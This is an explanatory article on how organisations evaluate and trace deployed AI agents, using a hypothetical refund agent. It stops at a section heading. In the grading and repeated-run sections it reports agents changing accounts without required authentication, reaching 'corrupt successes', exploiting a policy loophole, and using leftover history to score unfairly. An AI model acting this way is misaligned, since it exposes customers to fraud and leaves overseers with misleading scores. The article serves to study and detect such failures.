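# Evaluation and observability as preconditions for organisational trust in deployed AI agents

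## What does it mean for an organisation to trust an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools that read or change things outside the conversation. For example, an agent can look up a shop customer's order and refund it, whereas a chatbot can only explain the returns policy. Companies use agents to handle customer complaints, review contracts, check bank clients' credit and write software. McKinsey's survey report *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) describes firms that once worried about AI "saying the wrong thing" and now have to worry about it "doing the wrong thing", for instance by misusing a tool.

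Evaluation and observability are meant to limit such errors. Evaluation means scoring an agent's work, on defined tasks or in real use, against stated criteria. Observability is the ability to work out from recorded data what an agent did and why. Organisations often hear the stronger claim that without these practices people will not trust agents and use will not spread. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "trust" means, and researchers have used the word in at least two conflicting ways.

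### A refund agent and the people around it

At the start of December, Amazon Web Services launched customer-service AI agents that issue refunds, as the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

Suppose a customer tells a retailer that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The model cannot access the retailer's systems by itself. The software around it, called the harness, gives it the customer's message, the refund policy and a list of tools. The model requests a tool, such as the identity check, and the harness runs it and returns the result. The model then requests the order record, the refund and a confirmation email in turn. Each model call or tool call is a step, and the whole attempt, from request to finish, is a run. A second run on the same complaint may take a different route, because a model's output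 varies between attempts.

The AI developer Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Even a good model will refund the wrong kettle if the harness gives it the wrong order record. A retailer therefore has to trust the whole system, and a change to either part can change how trustworthy that system is.

The outcome is the state of the outside world after the run, as distinct from what the agent says it did. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message may say the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the same guide, Anthropic sketches a test for a refund agent that requires an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation. The test separately checks whether the system lists the refund as processed, and it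 also grades the agent's empathy. An agent can do well on some of these measures and fail on others. For example, it may send a customer a warm, clear message without issuing the refund, or it may refund a fraudster, who has no reason to complain.

Four groups have a stake in that refund, and each sees a different part of it. Service staff work beside the agent and pick up the cases it drops. They show trust by using it, and distrust by quietly redoing its work. The managers who pay for it see costs and complaint totals, and they show trust by funding it or giving it more kinds of request. Risk and compliance teams see policies, test results and incident reports, and they show trust by approving the agent, perhaps with a cap on refund size. Customers see the conversation and, some days later, their bank balance. They show trust by leaving the problem with the agent instead of demanding a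 person. California will make it easier for them to refuse the agent from 1 January, when a business must try to connect a customer caught in a chatbot loop with a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

"The organisation trusts the agent" is therefore shorthand for several decisions by different people, who may disagree. People may also use an agent without trusting it, as when a clerk's manager insists on it or a customer can find no phone number. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) makes the general point that controls or a lack of alternatives can lead people to cooperate with someone they do not trust.

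### Two theories of trust

Mayer and colleagues wrote about one person trusting another at work. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". In their model, a person first judges the other's ability, benevolence and integrity, influenced by how ready they are to trust people in general. If the resulting trust outweighs the perceived risk of the situation, they take the risk, for example by letting a subordinate handle an important account. The outcome then informs their view of the subordinate.

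A manager may let the refund agent pay out $20 unsupervised but not $2,000, because the larger payment puts more money at risk. The manager's opinion of the agent can be the same in both cases.

This definition is hard to apply to software because it covers only parties who seem to act with volition. In Mayer and colleagues' example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. It is unclear whether a refund agent is more like the subordinate or the rain. Nine years later, the engineering researchers Lee and See largely sidestepped this question in *Trust in automation*. They observed that people respond socially to technology, and allowed the trusted party to be either a person or an automated system. They define trust as an attitude, a belief-laden feeling that this party will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something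 to lose, and reliance as the behaviour that may follow.

Lee and See are mainly concerned with whether trust matches what the system can do, which they call calibration. When trust exceeds capability, people misuse the system. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, for example, failed to step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. When trust falls short of capability, people leave a useful system unused, as some paper-mill operators did when they rejected automated controllers. Trust can also be more or less specific. A clerk who knows that the agent handles cracked kettles well but muddles orders paid partly by gift card is in a better position than one who only thinks it is "quite good".

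Lee and See name three kinds of information that can support such trust: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Evaluation mainly supplies information about performance. A record of an agent's steps supplies some information about process, though a list of tool calls explains little about why the model made them.

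Mayer and colleagues treat close monitoring as a substitute for trust. In self-directed teams, they write, trust has to "take the place of supervision" because managers cannot observe everyone directly. They add that strong controls may stop trust from developing, since good conduct then looks like a response to the controls and is weak evidence about the person. A retailer whose clerks approve every refund by hand is barely vulnerable to its agent, so it has little need to trust it. Lee and See, by contrast, treat watching how a system performs as the way trust becomes justified.

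Checking an agent does conflict with trusting it, but Mayer and colleagues don't define trust as never checking. In their model people learn from results, so a manager can review past results and then stop looking. Lee and See also write that trust "supplants supervision" where direct observation is impractical. Much of the conflict disappears if we separate checks that inform the organisation about the agent from checks that intercept the agent's actions. A retailer that samples 200 of last month's refunds learns how good its agent is, but it was exposed to every one of those refunds when they went out. A retailer that makes a clerk approve each refund has removed most of the exposure, but it learns about the agent only if someone counts how often the clerk refuses. Live monitoring with alerts falls somewhere in between, because the first bad refund still goes out but fewer follow it. If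 evaluation does build trust, we should see the organisation relax its controls, for example by dropping approvals or raising the refund ceiling.

*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, combines both definitions in a single sequence. A person weighs how trustworthy the system seems (Lee and See's attitude) against the perceived risk, then decides whether to be vulnerable to it (Mayer and colleagues' willingness). Use follows if nothing else prevents it. In the paper's example, a driver claims to trust a navigation system but takes the usual road anyway. The distinction matters when reading survey evidence, because a question such as "how far do you trust the agent?" measures attitude, usage figures measure behaviour, and the two often differ.

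Wisniewski and colleagues also include in "risk" what a person stands to gain or lose without the system's help. The driver should compare the suggested route with the traffic on the usual one. Similarly, a retailer should compare the agent with its own clerks, including their mistakes and queues. Testing the agent provides only one side of that comparison, so a firm that has measured its agent accurately can still decide badly if it overestimates its staff.

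### The claim and the evidence behind it

In *One year of agentic AI*, Yee, Chui and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluation has to come before trust. They draw six lessons from more than 50 agent projects led by McKinsey and dozens of others. They describe agents that impress everyone in a demonstration but then produce poor output, or "AI slop" as users call it, for the people responsible for the actual work. When this happens, "users quickly lose trust in the agents, and adoption levels are poor." They therefore recommend that firms invest heavily in evaluations, with experts writing down the desired output for each of many inputs, sometimes thousands. They also recommend verifying the agent's performance at each step of the workflow, because a firm that tracks only outcomes will struggle to find out what went wrong.

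At a global bank, for example, whenever the agent's recommendation on compliance with intake guidelines differed from human judgement, the team looked for the gap in the logic, refined the criteria and ran the tests again. This reportedly made people much more likely to accept the agent's outputs.

This may well be true, and experience from 50 projects is some evidence for it. But Yee and colleagues offer it as an observation from their own firm's work, without measurements. They do not report how many projects lost their users' trust, how anyone gauged that trust, or whether projects with thorough evaluations kept it more often than projects without. The one figure they give for acceptance, near 95 percent, comes from an insurer whose reviewers could click on a point in an AI-written summary and jump to the highlighted passage behind it. That result concerns making output easy to check and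 has no earlier figure for comparison, and it tells us little about testing. McKinsey also has an interest in the advice, as the article ends by inviting readers to request a demo from the firm's software development arm.

A more basic problem is that, in this account, bad output causes the loss of trust, and missing tests matter only because teams that do not test tend to ship bad agents. If that is the mechanism, clerks would keep trusting a good refund agent that had no formal evaluation and lose trust in a poor one that had been tested diligently, even if they never saw a test result. These cases do not address the separate claim that people trust an agent *because* they know someone has tested it or because they can inspect its steps.

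In its 2026 survey report, McKinsey restates the broader position, calling trust, together with the practices that enable it, a "foundational requirement" for getting full value from AI. The respondents, from roughly 500 organisations, had responsibility or expertise in AI governance, risk or investment, so the answers reflect the views of those who fund and approve AI, and hardly at all those of clerks or customers. McKinsey's "AI Trust Maturity" score measures the maturity of a firm's strategy, governance and controls, so nobody can use it to show that controls produce trust.

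### Three readings of "precondition"

The word "precondition" hides at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

On one reading, trust in an agent is not *justified* without evaluation. This is a claim about good grounds, so it could be true even if every firm ignored it. It fits Lee and See's view that any mismatch between trust and capability is a fault. But the claim is not obvious, because a clerk who has watched the agent handle a thousand refunds knows a lot about its performance, even though nobody scored those runs against stated criteria. Perhaps she has good grounds to trust it with refunds for cracked kettles, but not with the rare fraudulent claim, which she would have no way of noticing.

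Another reading is that trust does not *arise* without evaluation. Two theories of trust count against this psychological claim in its strict form. Mayer and colleagues hold that people differ in how readily they trust before they have any information about the other party, and Lee and See list reputation and gossip among the things that shape trust in a system. A retailer's managers, for example, may trust a refund agent because a competitor uses one. The weaker claim worth testing is that, without evaluation, trust does not last long once people encounter the agent's mistakes. A competing hypothesis is that people trust untested agents too easily and continue to do so.

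The last reading is that *use* does not spread without evaluation. This is a claim about behaviour, which is an unreliable sign of trust. Use can spread without trust when managers order it or customers have no alternative. People can also trust a system without using it. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. If a refund agent is not adopted more widely after its pilot, the reason may be that nobody could test it properly or that connecting it to the payment system took too much work.

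## How do organisations test an agent before releasing it?

A retailer would test its refund agent on a copy of its order system, using invented orders and customers, and check what the agent did. In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic recommends collecting tasks from real failures, defining success, running each task several times, grading the runs, reading their records, and releasing a new version only if it passes. The advice draws on Anthropic's own agents and those of its customers, but the guide does not compare teams that followed the advice with teams that didn't.

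### Choosing and writing the tasks

Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks a good start, as long as they come from real failures, but many teams put off testing because they think they need hundreds. A team can begin with the checks its developers already do by hand before a release, then add failures from the bug tracker and support queue, starting with those that hurt users most. For the retailer, one such failure might be the agent refunding a kettle twice during the pilot.

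Mullen and Gunderman (2026), Google engineers who write about coding agents in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, see no point in formal tests until the agent can do routine work on its own codebase. Until then, they rely on instinct and daily use. This may suit developers who use their own coding agent all day and notice quickly when it gets worse. A retailer's developers would learn much less from using their refund agent themselves, because they rarely need refunds.

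Good tasks are hard to write. Anthropic's standard is that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. Suppose a customer reports a cracked kettle one day after the 30-day returns window closes. If two service managers disagree about whether she should get a refund, the agent's score on that task is mostly noise. Each task should also have a reference solution, a known answer that passes every grader, to show that the task is solvable and the graders work. When a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task itself is usually broken.

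Broken tests can distort a score badly. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research. A researcher at Anthropic noticed that a grader expecting 96.124991… was rejecting 96.12, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce some of the tasks exactly. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95 percent.

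The tasks also have to cover cases where the agent should not act. If every test customer deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everyone will pass every test. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) calls for four kinds of situation: ordinary requests, borderline ones, failures in something the agent depends on, and hostile or unauthorised requests. The failure cases are easy to forget, but if the order database times out and the agent takes this to mean that no order exists, it will turn away an honest customer.

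### The refund agent's test task

Here is one ordinary task for the refund agent. The customer paid $45 for a kettle, which arrived cracked six days ago. She is annoyed, and will give her name and postcode if asked. A second language model plays her part from these instructions, since the agent needs someone to talk to. The task has four checks:

- **Database:** at the end there is exactly one new refund, for $45, to the card that paid; the complaint is marked as resolved; and nothing else has changed.
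- **Identity:** a successful identity check comes before the refund.
- **Limit:** the agent never requests a refund above $100.
- **Tone:** the agent acknowledged the customer's frustration and explained clearly what would happen next.

This test is close to Anthropic's own sketch of a refund test, but stricter, because it requires the steps to happen in the right order and compares the whole database with the expected result. A grader that only looked for the tool calls required in the sketch would pass an agent that issued the refund before checking identity, or one that made the permitted refund and then a second one for $300.

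In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) used this kind of whole-database comparison for simulated customer service at a shop and an airline. They wrote each task so that the company's policy and the customer's wishes allowed only one correct final database, so a program could judge the outcome however the conversation went. This required careful preparation. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with one model and looked for ambiguity in the tasks with low success rates.

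The retailer must also decide how to combine the four results. Anthropic describes requiring every check to pass, setting a threshold for a weighted total, or mixing the two, and it recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts. An agent that verifies the customer and understands the problem but fails to pay her is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit shows how close an agent has come, but it is risky for deciding whether to release the agent, because a weighted total would let a warm tone make up for a missing identity check. It seems safer to require the agent to pass the database, identity and limit checks, and to score tone separately.

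### Code, LLM judges and people as graders

A program can check the database, the order of the calls and the amount. Tone needs either a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model used as a grader. The three kinds of grader compare as follows, largely by Anthropic's account:

| Grader | Cost and speed | Strengths | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Very cheap and fast | Gives the same verdict every time; easy to debug; good for database states, amounts and tool calls | Rejects valid answers in an unexpected form; misses nuance |
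| LLM judge | Dearer than code, far cheaper than people | Handles free text, tone and tasks with many good answers | Gives different verdicts on the same run; drifts from expert opinion unless someone calibrates it |
| Person | Expensive and slow, especially if an expert | Best available judgement on subjective cases; a standard for calibrating LLM judges | Reviewers disagree and get tired; they can cover only a few runs |

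*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) used a suite of LLM judges to grade customer-service runs. Grading each run cost about two cents and took a little over two minutes. At that rate, a retailer could grade 10,000 runs for about $200.

Anthropic advises grading with code wherever possible, using LLM judges where code will not work, and using people sparingly to check the other two. An LLM judge should grade one quality at a time and be allowed to answer "Unknown", so that it does not invent a verdict when it lacks information. For example, "Did the reply state when the money will arrive?" is a much better question for it than "Was the reply good?"

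Somebody still has to read a sample of traces, the step-by-step records of the runs, because a failing grade may be the grader's fault. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and used it to get the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader marked the run as a failure. An airline might not want its agent to exploit loopholes in its policy, but reviewers who saw only the score would not know that the agent had done so. Anthropic does not take scores at face value until someone has looked into the test and read some of its traces.

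### A correct refund without an identity check

Suppose that in the kettle task, the customer's first message includes her name and order number. The agent opens the order, sees that she bought the kettle last week, refunds $45 to the original card and sends a kind, clear email. The final database is correct, the refund is within the limit and the LLM judge gives the tone a good score, even though the agent never checked who she was.

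Skipping the identity check did no harm here, because the customer was genuine. But the agent may well also skip it for someone who found the order number on a discarded parcel and wants the refund as a gift voucher. A grader that checks only the final database can't detect the omission, because in this task the database looks the same either way. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this limit of their own scoring, under which a run can earn full marks even if the agent issues a return without getting the customer's explicit confirmation, as their policy requires. That policy, as reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), also requires the agent to authenticate customers at the start of every conversation, even if they have already supplied a user ID.

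Sharma and colleagues measured how often such breaches occur, using a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has LLM judges check each trace against them. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect outcome, 48 broke at least one rule. Many of the breaches were minor, and by far the most common was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. More worryingly, another model, o4-mini, changed customers' accounts without the required authentication seven times. Neither of the other two models in the study did this, although all three had similar outcome scores.

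In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) use the term "corrupt success" for a correct result that an agent reaches improperly. In their tests, 27 to 78 percent of successes were corrupt, depending on the model and setting. Their broad definition includes misstating a policy or leaving a question unanswered, as well as taking a forbidden action. An LLM judge first classified the cases, and the researchers confirmed about 94 percent of the airline cases by hand. Companies have since adopted better models, so these rates are probably out of date, but tests that check only the outcome still can't detect corrupt successes.

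Anthropic finds that grading the trace against an exact sequence of tool calls, as teams are often tempted to do, makes tests brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that nobody anticipated. It prefers to grade what the agent produced. Song sensibly proposes requiring a particular sequence only where the rule itself does, as with verifying identity before reading a customer's record. The refund agent may read the returns policy before or after it opens the order, so a test that required one sequence would fail good runs.

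Keeping the two grades separate also helps compliance officers, who need to know whether the agent was allowed to send the money and could not tell from a combined score.

### Running the same task several times

Running an agent once on each task is weak evidence of how it will perform, because it may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model's score on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 between runs, even though the software started in the same state each time.

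Each repetition needs a clean environment. If the retailer forgets to reset its test database, the agent will find on the second run that the kettle has already been refunded, rightly decline to pay again, and fail the test. Data left over from earlier runs can also raise scores. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the history of earlier attempts, which had stayed in the code repository.

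Two measures summarise repeated runs. Let *p* be the agent's chance of success on one attempt at a task, and suppose that *k* attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that all of them succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

An agent that succeeds on 75 percent of independent attempts has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and about a 42 percent chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3). Pass@k suits work where someone can pick the best of several attempts, as when a programmer asks for three drafts and keeps the one that runs. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where an agent has to behave consistently.

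Bhavsar, in *How to Build an Agent Evaluation Framework for Production AI*, an article for the monitoring-software vendor Splunk, goes further and claims that customers "experience pass^k". This is slightly misleading. A customer with one cracked kettle makes one attempt, and her chance of a proper refund is *p*. Pass^3 is the chance that three customers with the same complaint will all get a proper refund. That matters most to the retailer, which is responsible for all three refunds.

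Since *p* is unknown in practice, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If a team runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. This is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate for pass^3 is 40 percent. Cubing the observed success rate of 80 percent would give 51 percent, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

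The team then averages the estimates across tasks. It must estimate each task separately first because tasks differ in difficulty. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent built on the model Devstral-2 succeeded in 63.5 percent of its attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all of five attempts on about 10 percent of the tasks, and in at least one of five on over 99 percent. The measured figures were 49.1 percent and 76.2 percent. Evidently the agent almost always solved some tasks and almost never solved others.

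A retailer deciding which refunds to let its agent handle needs to know whether the agent's failures are random or concentrated in certain kinds of refund. If the agent fails a quarter of all refunds at random, the retailer can't pick out a safe subset to give it. An agent with the same overall pass rate might reliably handle refunds for cracked kettles but nearly always fail on split payments, and the retailer could then send the split payments to a clerk.

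A good score can fall sharply when a test also requires consistency and proper conduct. Cao and colleagues found that GPT-5 succeeded on 79 percent of single attempts at the retail tasks. It completed 58 percent of the tasks on all four attempts, but only 24 percent on all four without breaking any of the researchers' rules.

### How little 50 tasks prove

Suppose the refund agent passes 47 of 50 tasks, or 94 percent. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The textbook formula gives 87.4 to 100.6 percent here, but a success rate above 100 percent is impossible. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the formula gives erratic results when the observed rate is very high or very low, especially in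 small samples.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends either Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval for small test sets. If *q* is the observed pass rate, *n* the number of tasks and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 47 passes out of 50, this gives a pass rate of roughly 84 to 98 percent, so the retailer's agent might be failing anywhere from one refund in 50 to one in six.

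A perfect score also leaves the failure rate uncertain. An agent with a failure rate *f* will pass 50 independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − *f*)^50. This probability is still 5 percent when *f* is about 5.8 percent, so an agent that passes all 50 could have a failure rate that high. For a retailer with 10,000 refunds a month, that would mean 580 mishandled refunds. If an agent passes all *n* tasks, its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. To show that the agent fails less than once in 100 refunds, the retailer would need about 300 successes without a failure, and for less than once in 1,000 it would need about 3,000.

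Even these figures assume that the tasks are a random sample of what customers will ask. A suite built from past failures is not, so good results on it may not carry over to real service. Running each of the 50 tasks five times shows more precisely how the agent handles those tasks, but it does not reduce the uncertainty about other tasks, so the 250 runs do not count as 250 independent pieces of evidence.

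Anthropic's recommendation to start with 20 to 50 tasks is reasonable for early development. The company argues that changes at that stage tend to have large effects, which a small suite can detect, and that more mature agents may need larger and harder suites. If a new prompt lifts the refund agent from 25 passes to 40, the developers can be confident that it helped. But 50 tasks are too few to show a risk committee that the agent fails less than 1 percent of the time. Anyone who tells the committee that "the agent passed its tests" should also say how many tests there were.

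### Testing single behaviours

Another weakness of an overall score is that developers can see it move by a few points on a large benchmark and have no idea why, a problem Mullen and Gunderman describe from their work on coding agents. Google's engineers therefore also use what they call behavioural evaluations, which test one observable action at a time, such as whether the agent asks a question when the request is vague or runs the validator after editing a build file. Their worked example asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View, California, and checks only that it searched the web, because the aim is to catch an agent that answers from memory.

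Mullen and Gunderman suggest starting with one recent mistake and writing a test for the action the agent missed. A retailer could do this with the skipped identity check. The test can be strict if the task has one best solution. If the agent might take a surprising but correct route, they recommend a looser check of the result, perhaps by an LLM judge. They regard these tests mainly as protection against making the agent worse, and reserve the large benchmarks for judging whether it can do the whole job.

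Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, took a deployed agent for ordering food and drink and broke one component at a time. When they disabled the rule for escalating difficult cases, the overall pass rate fell by only 4.6 points, while the pass rate on the escalation tests fell by 50. Across six such faults, the overall pass rate fell by between 1.7 and 5.9 points, while the pass rate on the relevant group of tests fell by between 25 and 91. Anyone watching only the overall score could have mistaken most of these faults for ordinary variation.

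Zhang and colleagues point out that the large drops are partly built in, since they wrote each group of tests to check the component they later broke. They learned more from how little the overall score moved. They also chose the faults themselves and tested only the conventional code around the model, without calling the model, so we can learn little from the experiment about lapses by the model itself. Their rule of reporting a component without tests as "uncovered", never as 100 percent, is still worth copying. Their system flagged four of the 23 groups this way, including the one for choosing tools.

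### Setting the release gate

Before a team can set a pass mark, it has to separate capability tests from regression tests, a distinction Anthropic makes. Capability tests measure what an agent can do, and their pass rate should start low so that there is room to improve. Regression tests check that an agent can still do what it did before, so their pass rate should stay close to 100 percent. If the refund agent handles 60 percent of split payments, up from none last month, it is improving. The same score on refunds for cracked kettles, which it could already handle, would mean that something has broken and needs urgent attention. Once the agent handles split payments reliably, those tasks can move into the regression suite.

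A release gate is a check that a new version of the agent must pass before it reaches users. Changes that the retailer did not choose must also count as new versions. When a supplier retires a model and substitutes another, Song treats the switch as a release, because the agent's behaviour can change even if no one edits the code.

Song would run each task three to five times. For safety rules, every run of every task must pass. For ordinary quality, the agent should pass all its runs on about 95 percent of the tasks. In a made-up example, a developer edits the prompt of an agent that approves product reviews, and its overall score rises from 91.0 to 93.5 percent. The edited agent also approves three reviews containing personal data, so the release gate blocks it. Song's gate also limits how often the agent may escalate cases it could have resolved, so that it can't avoid every mistake by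 handing all its work to people.

Like any other test, a 100 percent requirement will stop agents that break safety rules often but miss many that break them rarely. Suppose the retailer has 20 safety tasks and runs each five times. An agent that breaks a safety rule in 1 percent of runs, regardless of the task, has a 37 percent chance of completing all 100 runs without a breach.

Gates can also block harmless changes. Mullen and Gunderman advise against holding up a code change because of a single noisy run, and prefer to run tests in batches and track pass rates over time. Their approach suits ordinary quality tests better than identity checks, where one confirmed breach is reason enough to stop and investigate.

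It is hard to tell a real decline in quality scores from chance. Suppose the old version of the refund agent passed 47 tasks out of 50 and the new one passes 44. The new version fails four tasks that the old one passed, and passes one that the old one failed. Song recommends McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks where the two versions' results differ. If neither version were better, five such tasks would split four to one or more unevenly, in either direction, 37.5 percent of the time, so the drop of six percentage points could easily be due to chance.

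*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that allows for such uncertainty with three possible verdicts. The gate estimates the risk that the new version is worse by a meaningful margin, three percentage points by default. If this risk is at least 80 percent, the gate blocks the release. If it is between 50 and 80 percent, a person reviews the evidence, and if it is below 50 percent, the version passes the statistical check. A retailer whose agent pays out money would probably want human review to start at a risk well below 50 percent.

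Organisations can also test the gate itself. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports experiments that measured how often a gate raised an alarm when nothing had changed, and how large a decline had to be for the gate to detect it. With the traffic then available, the gate detected only large declines. Without similar tests, few organisations can know how much reassurance a pass from their own gate should give them.

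### How Descript and Bolt built their suites

Descript makes a video-editing agent, and a video edit often has no single correct result. According to Anthropic, its team built its tests around three demands a user might make: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. People graded the results at first. LLM judges later took over, using criteria from the product team, and people still check the judges from time to time. Descript keeps separate test suites for measuring quality and for catching regressions. Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) add in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* that the company replays tests drawn from real users' projects. When it considers changing the model, it gets results on quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours. Signs of user dissatisfaction now help guide this work.

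Bolt, whose agent builds apps, began building tests much later, when many people were already using the agent. In three months its team built a system that runs the agent and grades its work. Programs analyse the code without running it, other agents try out the finished apps in a browser, and LLM judges assess qualities such as whether the agent followed its instructions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also started without formal tests, relying on feedback from employees and outside users. Anthropic added formal tests later, first for narrow matters such as concise answers and file edits, and then for harder ones such as over-engineering.

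These are success stories from a supplier's guide, and they do not include figures for trust or use before and after the tests. But Bolt's agent became widely used without a formal evaluation suite, so formal evaluation is not strictly necessary for adoption. People who ask an agent to build an app can see whether it works, whereas a retailer's customers and managers cannot see that the refund agent skipped an identity check.

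## What does a step-by-step record of an agent's work contain?

To find a skipped identity check, the retailer needs the trace of that run. Each entry in a trace is a span, which records one piece of work, usually a model call, a tool call or a call to another agent. A span contains its start and end times, its own ID, the trace's ID and the ID of its parent, the span that started it. Software can use the parent IDs to arrange scattered spans into a tree.

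Engineers used traces to follow web requests between services long before they used them for agents. They can often work out what ordinary software did from its code and input. But an agent's steps vary between runs, so without a record nobody can be sure which steps it took.

### One refund, span by span

Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle gives her name and postcode in her first message, and the harness attaches her order record. The run might leave the trace below, shown with invented figures. A "chat" span is a model call, and tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write.

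| Span | Time (seconds) | Input | Result | Tokens in / out | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent refund-agent | 0.0–16.4 | Complaint, order record | Reply promising one $45 refund | 13,100 / 355 | None |
| ├ chat | 0.0–1.8 | Instructions, complaint, order record | Request for the returns policy | 2,100 / 45 | None |
| ├ execute_tool look_up_policy | 1.8–2.0 | "Damaged goods" | Refund within 30 days, after an identity check | – | None |
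| ├ chat | 2.0–3.7 | Everything so far | Request for an identity check | 2,600 / 60 | None |
| ├ execute_tool check_identity | 3.7–4.3 | Name, postcode | Match | – | None |
| ├ chat | 4.3–6.2 | Everything so far | Request for a $45 refund | 2,700 / 55 | None |
| ├ execute_tool issue_refund | 6.2–11.2 | Order number, $45 | None | – | Timeout |
| ├ chat | 11.2–13.0 | Everything so far | Second request for a $45 refund | 2,800 / 55 | None |
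| ├ execute_tool issue_refund | 13.0–13.9 | Order number, $45 | Accepted | – | None |
| └ chat | 13.9–16.4 | Everything so far | Final reply | 2,900 / 140 | None |

The times show a compliance officer that the identity check finished before the agent first tried to pay, and the result shows that the customer passed. The inputs show how much the agent tried to refund. A manager checking why the run was slow can see that a refund call that timed out took five of the 16 seconds. The token counts show why the run cost what it did. The harness resends the whole conversation with each model call, so the model reads the complaint five times.

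The timeout is the worrying entry because the payment service may have paid even though the harness received no answer. If so, the customer has received $90, but the agent has told her about only $45. The trace shows that a double payment is possible, but the retailer has to check its payment records to find out whether it happened. Many payment services let the caller attach a unique key to a request so that repeating it does not pay twice. If the refund tool records that key among its inputs, anyone reading the trace can tell that the second attempt was harmless.

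Developers also have to decide what counts as one span. Holloran (2026) advises in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that the span for a model call should include any automatic retries, since otherwise a failed attempt followed by a success can look like one fast call. That makes sense for measuring delays, but for payments it seems safer to give each attempt its own span, because a single refund span could hide two requests for money.

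### OpenTelemetry's names for the steps

If every supplier named these fields differently, the retailer would have to rewrite its searches whenever it changed suppliers. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting data about running software, therefore publishes shared names, which it calls semantic conventions. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `create_agent` for setting up an agent, usually on a remote service, and `invoke_agent` for giving it a task. The kettle trace has no `create_agent` span because the retailer set up its agent earlier. A companion document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, covers model calls and the `execute_tool` operation for running a tool.

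Each span then has attributes, or named fields. The main ones answer the following questions:

| Question | Attribute | Present by default? |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of step was this? | `gen_ai.operation.name` | Yes |
| Which agent ran, and which version of it? | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | If available |
| Which conversation does the run belong to? | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | If available |
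| Which model did the harness ask for, and which one answered? | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | If available |
| Which tool ran? | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Yes |
| How much text did the model read and write? | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Yes |
| What sort of error ended the step? | `error.type` | If there was one |
| What instructions did the model have? | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
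| What did the customer and the model write? | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |
| What did the agent ask the tool to do? | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | No |
| What did the tool return? | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No |

The last four rows are "opt-in", meaning the recording software should leave them out unless someone switches them on. A default trace of the kettle run would therefore show that `check_identity` ran for 0.6 seconds without an error, and that `issue_refund` then ran twice. It would not show how much money the agent requested or whether the customer passed the check. A check that returns "no match" has still run correctly, so it leaves the error field empty.

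So a default trace can show that an agent never called the identity check, but not that it called the check and ignored the result. The retailer could largely fix this by adding two custom attributes, the result of the check and the refund amount, without storing any of the conversation.

### Are the conventions finished?

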